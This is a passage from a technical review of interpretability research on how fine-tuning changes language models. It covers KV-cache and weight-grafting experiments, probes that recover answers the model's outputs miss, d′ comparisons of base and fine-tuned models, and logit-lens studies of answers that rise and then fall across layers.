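At the lowest learning rate shown, answering in German depends on the fine-tuned cache. At higher LoRA rates, either the cache or the fine-tuned weights can usually produce it alone. When all weights are trained at the highest rate, the behaviour comes mostly from the weights in use during the answer, although the model still answers in German almost every time. *KV-Cache Patching* used LoRA at a rate of 0.00001 for its main results, so they show one possible outcome of training, not a fixed property of answering in German. The results for JSON extraction and semantic parsing varied less with the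 learning rate. Even at a LoRA rate of 0.0001, the fine-tuned cache produced neither behaviour in the base model.

The three models have at most 8 billion parameters, and each adapter learned one narrow task. Evidence from larger models is indirect. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) exchanged caches between released versions of models with 30 to 750 billion parameters. On one task, looking up a value in a long list of records, the pretrained base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) usually restated the question and scored 0%. With the chat version's cache, it scored 91% on prompts of about 2,000 tokens. This fits the idea that a cache can determine how a base model responds, even at that size.

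But the two versions differ by a full course of post-training rather than one LoRA adapter, and some pairs were less compatible. After an update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the earlier version's cache lowered the new version's score on the longest prompts from 55% to 13%.

### Fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens only

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, chose the weights token by token to test where in the prompt a model picks up a particular fact. Exchanging the whole prompt's cache can't show this. They fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on short texts about films. Some films were invented, and others were real but had shuffled casts, so the models had to learn the facts from these texts.

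Each test prompt named one actor and ended just before the co-star's name, as in "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". For each token in turn, the software loaded either the pretrained or the fine-tuned weights, ran the layers, and added the new keys and values to the cache. The model could therefore process a later token with pretrained weights while attending to keys and values that the fine-tuned weights had computed for the actor's name. The model succeeded if the co-star's name was among its five most probable next tokens.

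Accuracy was close to that of the fully fine-tuned model when fine-tuned weights were used only at the first actor's name and the last token. It was near zero, as in the pretrained model, when they were used everywhere except those two places. With fine-tuned weights at the last token alone, Gemma and Llama 3 did well, while GPT-2 XL and Pythia did much worse. GPT-2 XL seemed to rely most on the name.

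This method swaps a layer's weights but keeps its current input, so it changes only what the layer adds to that input. If the answer appears only after the swap, the new weights must have contributed something that the old weights didn't produce from the same input. Activation patching doesn't isolate the layer in this way, because a hidden state patched in at layer l carries over everything the other run computed in lower layers. If the answer then appears, the experimenter can't tell whether layer l retrieved the fact or only passed it on.

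The test was lenient. In one example, Gemma had fine-tuned weights only at the last token and gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct "Uta" 0.8%, which counted as a success because "Uta" ranked fifth. Using fine-tuned weights at only one of the two places looked less effective when Nief and colleagues required a higher rank, and also after gentler training, with a lower learning rate and unrelated text mixed in. Together with the German results, the effect of gentler training suggests that harder training makes a model more likely to learn redundant routes to the same output. When they trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about recent films, the two places still mattered most, but their effect was weaker.

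### One film fact, two routes

In one of the invented films, "The Day", Sarah Alexander stars with Annette O'Toole. A model that has learned this should predict "Annette" after "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with".

On the first route, which Nief and colleagues call enrichment, the model adds the fact while it processes the name. The fine-tuned layers at "Sarah Alexander" put information about O'Toole into the hidden states there, and so into the cached keys and values. The pretrained attention weights can already look up a person's co-star, so at "with" the model can use them to retrieve this information as it would a fact learned in pretraining.

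On the second route, called recall, the pretrained weights process the actor's name and add nothing about the new film. At the last token, "with", attention carries over the actor's identity from the earlier tokens, and the context indicates that a co-star's name should come next. The fine-tuned weights at "with" then supply "Annette".

A language model trained only on sentences that name O'Toole before Alexander usually can't answer when the prompt names Alexander first. Nief and colleagues used this known weakness to find out which parts of a model do the recalling. They took a model trained on one order and, at the last token, inserted parts of another model that had learned both. In Gemma and Llama 3, inserting the feed-forward parts and the matrices that write attention's results into the residual stream, both from the last quarter of the layers, restored most of the performance. Leaving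 out those matrices lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3.

On the recall route, fine-tuning in the upper layers provides the content of the answer, so these layers do more than refine what lower layers have found. Removing the fine-tuning from the top quarter of a model that depends on this route would probably remove the film fact.

### Why similar curves can hide different routes

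Suppose that two fine-tuned models, E and R, have 32 layers and identical curves at "with". The probability of "Annette" stays near zero up to layer 24 and then climbs to 0.90. Model E relies on enrichment and model R on recall. Switching off fine-tuning at one place at a time would separate them (these numbers are invented):

| Fine-tuned weights | Probability in E | Probability in R |
|---|---|---|
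| At all tokens | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| At all tokens except the name | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| At all tokens except the last | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The curves can match because the logit lens is applied to the sum of everything added to the last position's residual stream. In E, attention in layers 25 to 32 may copy a vector that favours "Annette" from earlier positions. In R, the feed-forward parts of the same layers may produce that vector. Applying the lens between the two parts of each layer could reveal the difference, unless the feed-forward parts must convert what attention copies before it favours "Annette".

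Applying the lens at the name wouldn't settle where fine-tuning takes effect either. The readout at "Alexander" estimates the next word, such as "starred", so "Annette" could have a probability near zero there even if the hidden state contained the new fact.

A change seen in the upper layers can also begin in the cache of lower layers. Tao and colleagues ran the updated DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its predecessor's cache and traced the effect on attention at layer 37. Replacing only that layer's cache changed the attention output by 0.019 on their relative measure. Feeding in the hidden state that lower layers had produced with the old cache changed it by 0.473. The difference at layer 37 therefore came mostly from what earlier layers had drawn from the prompt.

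A curve that tracks only the first answer token misses even more when the change affects where an answer ends. When asked which of two bands was still together, the updated model answered "Switchfoot" and stopped, but with the old cache it answered "Switchfoot is still together." On HotpotQA, the first token changed in only 6% of answers, but another 24% began with the same token and differed later.

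### The boundary experiment, divided by token

Chen and colleagues removed the upper LoRA matrices for both prompt and answer tokens. They propose that the lower matrices help mainly with understanding the input. If so, an adapter should lose most of its benefit if it is turned off for the prompt tokens.

Rajput ran almost the same test with LoRA adapters for GSM8K and HotpotQA, two of the tasks Chen and colleagues used. Qwen3-1.7B processed all but the last prompt token without the adapter, then processed that token and generated its answer with the adapter. GSM8K scores are percentages of correct answers, and HotpotQA scores are F1.

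| Task | No adapter | Adapter only from the last prompt token onwards | Adapter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.4 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| HotpotQA, 2,000-token prompts | 42.7 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| HotpotQA, 8,000-token prompts | 43.3 | 67.9 | 72.5 |

When the adapter left the model's processing of nearly all of the prompt unchanged, it kept about 90% of its benefit on GSM8K and 75% to 84% on HotpotQA. The GSM8K figure is uncertain because the model without an adapter reached the 160-token limit on every problem, which probably lowered its score. A second training run lost 0.8 points instead of 4.6.

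These results are evidence against the view that the adapter mainly helps the model understand the question as it processes the prompt. They are still compatible with another form of content extraction, in which the lower layers at the answer tokens select information from a prompt that the base model has processed. Performance on HotpotQA, which requires searching through articles, depended somewhat more on the adapter's effect on prompt processing.

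A fuller test would give the switch one index for the layer and another for the token:

W_l + g_(l,t) · B_l A_l

Two groups of layers and two groups of tokens give 16 combinations for each task. I expect the upper matrices to matter least on the prompt, since Csordás and colleagues found that skipping upper layers there barely affected later tokens. Until someone runs such a test, the statement "the adaptation lies below layer 20" leaves open whether those layers act on the prompt or on the answer. A boundary that works for arithmetic may also fail for a fact that the model recalls in the top quarter of its layers.

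## Can a correct answer be present in the middle layers and missing from the output?

A correct answer can be present in the middle layers and missing from the output, at least in models with up to 12 billion parameters. One small model answers a set of logic questions no better than chance, although a probe recovers the right answers almost perfectly from its hidden states. In another model, the right answer ranks first in several middle layers before a wrong one replaces it. A low ground-truth probability is therefore weak evidence that a model has not yet computed the content of its answer.

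### Decodable, readable and expressed

An answer is decodable at a layer if a probe can recover it from the hidden states there, readable if the unembedding scores it above competing answers, and expressed if the model outputs it. An answer can be decodable without being readable because the unembedding has one fixed direction for each token, while a probe can learn whichever direction separates right answers from wrong ones. An answer can also be readable without being expressed, since Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. They also warn that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

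Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Across 1,200 questions, half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a reversed negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe at layer 18, tested on logical structures it hadn't seen in training, reached an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

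Most of this information also reached the output layer. The model's log-odds of YES over NO had an AUC of 0.89 without a probe. The model favoured YES in every case, but more strongly when the conclusion was valid. When Villuri and colleagues moved the decision threshold from zero to a fitted value, accuracy rose to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82% and largely preserved the ranking of the questions. For an invalid conclusion, a ground-truth curve would follow the probability of NO. That probability ended below one half every time, even though the log-odds usually separated valid from invalid conclusions.

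The probe's advantage over the log-odds was smaller in larger models. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher, compared with 0.076 higher in the 0.6B model. The 8B model also made format errors, since 113 of its 1,200 free answers contained neither YES nor NO. When the software restricted the model to those two words, its accuracy rose from 85% to 94%.

Probes don't always find a hidden answer. In a second task, the 0.6B model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves. On long paths, the probe had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the log-odds, so there was almost nothing to recover.

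### A measure that ignores bias

Laubrock compared probes with answers in six base models and their fine-tuned versions, using a measure from the psychology of perception called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose the question is whether a statement is true, and the model's score for each statement is log P(True) − log P(False). If the scores of true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. The difference between one score drawn from each curve then has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, which gives

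AUC = Φ(d′ / √2), or d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means chance, 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and 3 to an AUC of 0.98. Perfect ordering would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock caps it according to the size of the sample, at 3.64 for 100 pairs of statements and 4.54 for 748.

Adding the same number to every score moves both curves together and leaves d′ unchanged, so a model that always answers "False" can still have a high d′. A reliably negative d′ means that false statements tend to get higher scores for "True" than true ones do, which a badly placed threshold like the one in Qwen3-0.6B couldn't cause.

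### Negated statements, where fine-tuning helped

Laubrock's clearest results come from public data consisting of 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The probes read the last token of the prompt at a layer two thirds of the way through the model.

| Model | Probe, base model (d′) | Answers, base model (d′) | Answers, final version (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
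| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The probes reached the maximum in every base model, but the answers did so in only two. The values for the Gemma base models are less reliable, because those models gave "True" and "False" together less than a third of the total probability. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released intermediate checkpoints, the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining.

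The probes are weaker evidence than Laubrock claims that the base models had already combined the fact with the negation. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a probe trained on them can succeed by detecting whether the city and country belong together and reversing the result. A probe trained on statements without "not" supports this explanation. Applied to the negated statements, it ordered them the wrong way round in both base models (−1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus). After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ordered them correctly (0.69 and 3.05). The base models clearly represented the information needed for the answer, but fine-tuning may have taught them to combine it, not just to report a result they already had.

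### Where the improvement arose

In Laubrock's hybrids of Apertus, the first 12 fine-tuned layers, with 20 base layers above them, were enough to reach the maximum score. The first 8 produced only part of the improvement. Removing the fine-tuning above layer 12 did not measurably lower the score, as Chen and colleagues would predict.

Activation patching then showed which tokens carried the change. On a subset of 100 pairs, d′ was 0.34 in the OLMo 2 base model and 3.09 after supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock ran the base model but replaced its hidden states for the tokens of the statement, at layer 12 only, with those of the fine-tuned model. This raised d′ to 2.59, so the share of the improvement that it transferred was

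(2.59 − 0.34) / (3.09 − 0.34) = 0.82

The base model's upper layers could evidently use the fine-tuned states without being fine-tuned themselves. The same swap transferred 33% at layer 16 and nothing from layer 20 upwards, because by then the relevant information had moved to the tokens after the statement. When the statement came before the question, the share at layer 12 was still 75%. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement even before the question appears.

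The other models relied less on the statement's own tokens, which transferred at most 45% of the improvement in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In Apertus, the tokens after the statement already carried 96% of the improvement at layer 10. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement carried 90% at layer 16 of 48. By about the middle of each model, the tokens after the statement carried nearly all of the improvement.

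Ground-truth curves at the answer position could look the same in OLMo 2 and Apertus despite this difference, as they could for the two routes to a film fact.

### Judging authorship, where fine-tuning did harm

The same fine-tuning made the models worse at another judgment, whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Laubrock tested this on 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries. The probes had a median d′ of 1.35, 2.66 and 3.70 on these sets, respectively. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well on the chats and were almost perfect on the other two sets, so the clues were mostly ordinary features of style.

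The models made little use of these clues in their answers, and many ordered the texts backwards. The final version of Qwen3 8B, for example, had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper passages. The final versions scored lower than their base models in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Individual results were fragile, since only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease under all three wordings of the prompt.

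On the textbook summaries, the lower layers were enough to produce the harm:

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus (d′) | OLMo 2 (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned (first 8 in Apertus, first 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

Removing the fine-tuning from the upper layers therefore didn't restore the judgment. In Apertus, it made the judgment worse than in either original model, which can happen with hybrids on near-chance tasks. On the chat messages, the effect of fine-tuning appeared in both models with the first 16 fine-tuned layers but not with the first 8.

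Other researchers can't repeat the authorship tests, because the chats are unpublished, the newspaper texts are confidential and the textbook summaries are under copyright. The negated statements are public, and Laubrock provides a script that reruns their main analyses.

Laubrock also tested whether training data alone could change how a model uses such clues, by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news articles labelled as human or AI. On the newspaper passages, d′ was 2.18 with correct labels and −0.06 with random ones. On the chats, d′ with correct labels was −0.58, apparently because the features that mark AI-written news indicate human writing in chat messages.

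Probes fitted to one model's hidden states for the texts worked almost as well on the other model's, so this adapter seems to have changed how the model used its encoding of the text more than it changed the encoding itself. Random labels also changed the hidden states at the answer position considerably but barely changed most of the answers.

### Do late layers suppress the right count?

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave small open models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, and Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

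Linear probes did much better. In most layers, they recovered the count from the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy on words outside their training data. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Some of the information is therefore lost, or becomes harder to decode, before it reaches that token.

Datta and colleagues attribute the rest of the failure to suppression in the last layers. They applied the logit lens to about 100 wrongly answered prompts and measured the gap

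Δp = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct count)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. In the last layer, attention widened it by 9 points and the feed-forward part by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward part widened the gap by about 7.5 points, and attention added almost nothing.

These figures don't establish suppression. If the wrong count led the correct one by exactly 1 logit at every layer, their probabilities might be 0.020 and 0.007 in a middle layer, and 0.69 and 0.26 at the output. The gap would grow from 0.013 to 0.43, even though the correct count became far more probable and its log-odds against the wrong count stayed the same. The gap must also end up positive, because the sample contains only wrong answers. Showing suppression would require a fall in the log-odds of the correct count against the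 wrong one.

Activation patching provides better evidence, because Datta and colleagues scored it by differences in logits. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on a prompt and on a version with a different word or letter, then copied the output of one attention head in the last layer from the first run into the second. This moved the model away from the correct count for the original prompt, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. But they used only prompts on which the model already favoured the correct count, so the result doesn't directly explain the failures.

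The curves looked similar in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in instruction-tuned versions, where accuracy was still only around 40%. If the last layers suppress the count, they do so in the base models too, so removing LoRA from those layers wouldn't prevent it. Datta and colleagues didn't test a fix for the failures.

### Answers that rise and then fall

A fall in a word's probability is easier to establish when that probability has first risen. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 questions with one-word answers, with and without an instruction not to use the answer word. Given the instruction, the model still used the word in 5% of samples when its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was at least 0.8.

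Without the instruction, the logit lens shows the probability of these most tempting words rising late and almost identically in every group, to 0.93 or 0.94. With the instruction, their average probability keeps rising and ends at 0.86 when the model breaks the rule. When the model obeys, the probability peaks around layer 25 (the layers are numbered 0 to 27), then falls to 0.22. The study defines obedience by the model's most probable answer, which partly guarantees the low final value but not the earlier peak.

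The study also took the hidden state at the answer position from the run without the instruction and inserted it into the run with the instruction. Below layer 18, this made almost no difference. When the model had followed the instruction, the swap raised the word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 figure is less informative than it looks, because only the output calculation follows that layer, so the swap reproduces the answer given without the instruction.

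Replacing the state at layer 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07, so the last two layers must have removed at least 0.31 of the 0.38. The inserted state came from a run without the instruction, so these layers took the instruction's effect from earlier positions through attention. Some of the drop might instead reflect a mismatch between the two runs. If it doesn't, this model was still taking decisive information from the prompt in the last 10% of its layers, well past the point where Chen and colleagues would expect only refinement.

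*In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes a case where the correct answer appears in the middle layers and is then lost. The study gave Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, classification prompts whose worked examples had misleading labels. Accuracy measured with the logit lens was about 100% at layers 9 to 11, both with these prompts and with the control prompts. By layer 14, it had dropped to 0% with the misleading labels and 49% with the control prompts. Activation patching also showed the correct answer being overridden in the same upper layers.

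The control's accuracy also fell by about half, so misleading labels explain only part of the drop. The lens may also exaggerate the earlier success if it is biased toward the correct label at those layers regardless of the text. The difference between the two conditions is credible because both use the same lens and target word, but the 100% figure could still be too high.

### Do internal signals predict whether an answer is right?

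In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a chat model's answer was correct. The classifiers used logit-lens features from every layer, including how spread out the probabilities were and where the model's chosen token ranked. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the classifiers were right 73% to 78% of the time across six models.

The benefit depended heavily on the model. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing the more common outcome. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 77% and 74%. Features from all the layers below the last predicted correctness better than features from the last layer alone, although they also gave the classifier many more inputs.

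Liu and colleagues show that the middle layers contain useful signs of whether an answer will be right, which a ground-truth curve doesn't measure. Their result doesn't establish that the right answer was present when the output was wrong, because the features describe the model's confidence and the token it chose, and a model can show uncertainty about a fact it has never learned. Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text can predict correctness as well as probes on hidden states.

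### What a flat or falling curve leaves open

Chen and colleagues' account holds only if the flat stretch of the curve is where the model extracts content, and the logic questions show why it need not be. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe's AUC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4, rose through the middle layers and levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16. By then the model had assembled most of the relevant information, but the probability of NO would still have ended below one half. This supports the idea that the model assembles content before the answer is readable. It also counts against treating the start of the climb as the end of extraction, because extraction may have ended many layers earlier or, as with the forbidden words, may still be going on.

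Fine-tuning could also raise a curve without teaching the model any new reasoning. If an adapter only shifted the balance between YES and NO, as the four worked examples did, the correct answer would become much more probable on every invalid conclusion, but the model would still rank the conclusions as before.

A rise and then a fall in an answer's probability is even harder to explain as extraction followed by refinement. The fall may sometimes be harmless, for example if "Paris" is probable in the middle layers but the model begins its answer with "The capital is". The forbidden word becomes less probable because the model applies an instruction, while the correct label is replaced by a wrong one. OLMo2-32B's drop in accuracy at its last layer could have any of these causes. A tuned lens might even hide such a fall, because it is trained to match the final output.

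Tracking the log-odds between the correct answer and the one that replaces it across layers, for each example, would distinguish a real reversal from a change of wording. Patching could then test whether the upper layers cause the reversal. If the reversal appears only after fine-tuning and disappears when the upper LoRA matrices are removed, those matrices have changed the content of the answer, even if they also changed its wording.
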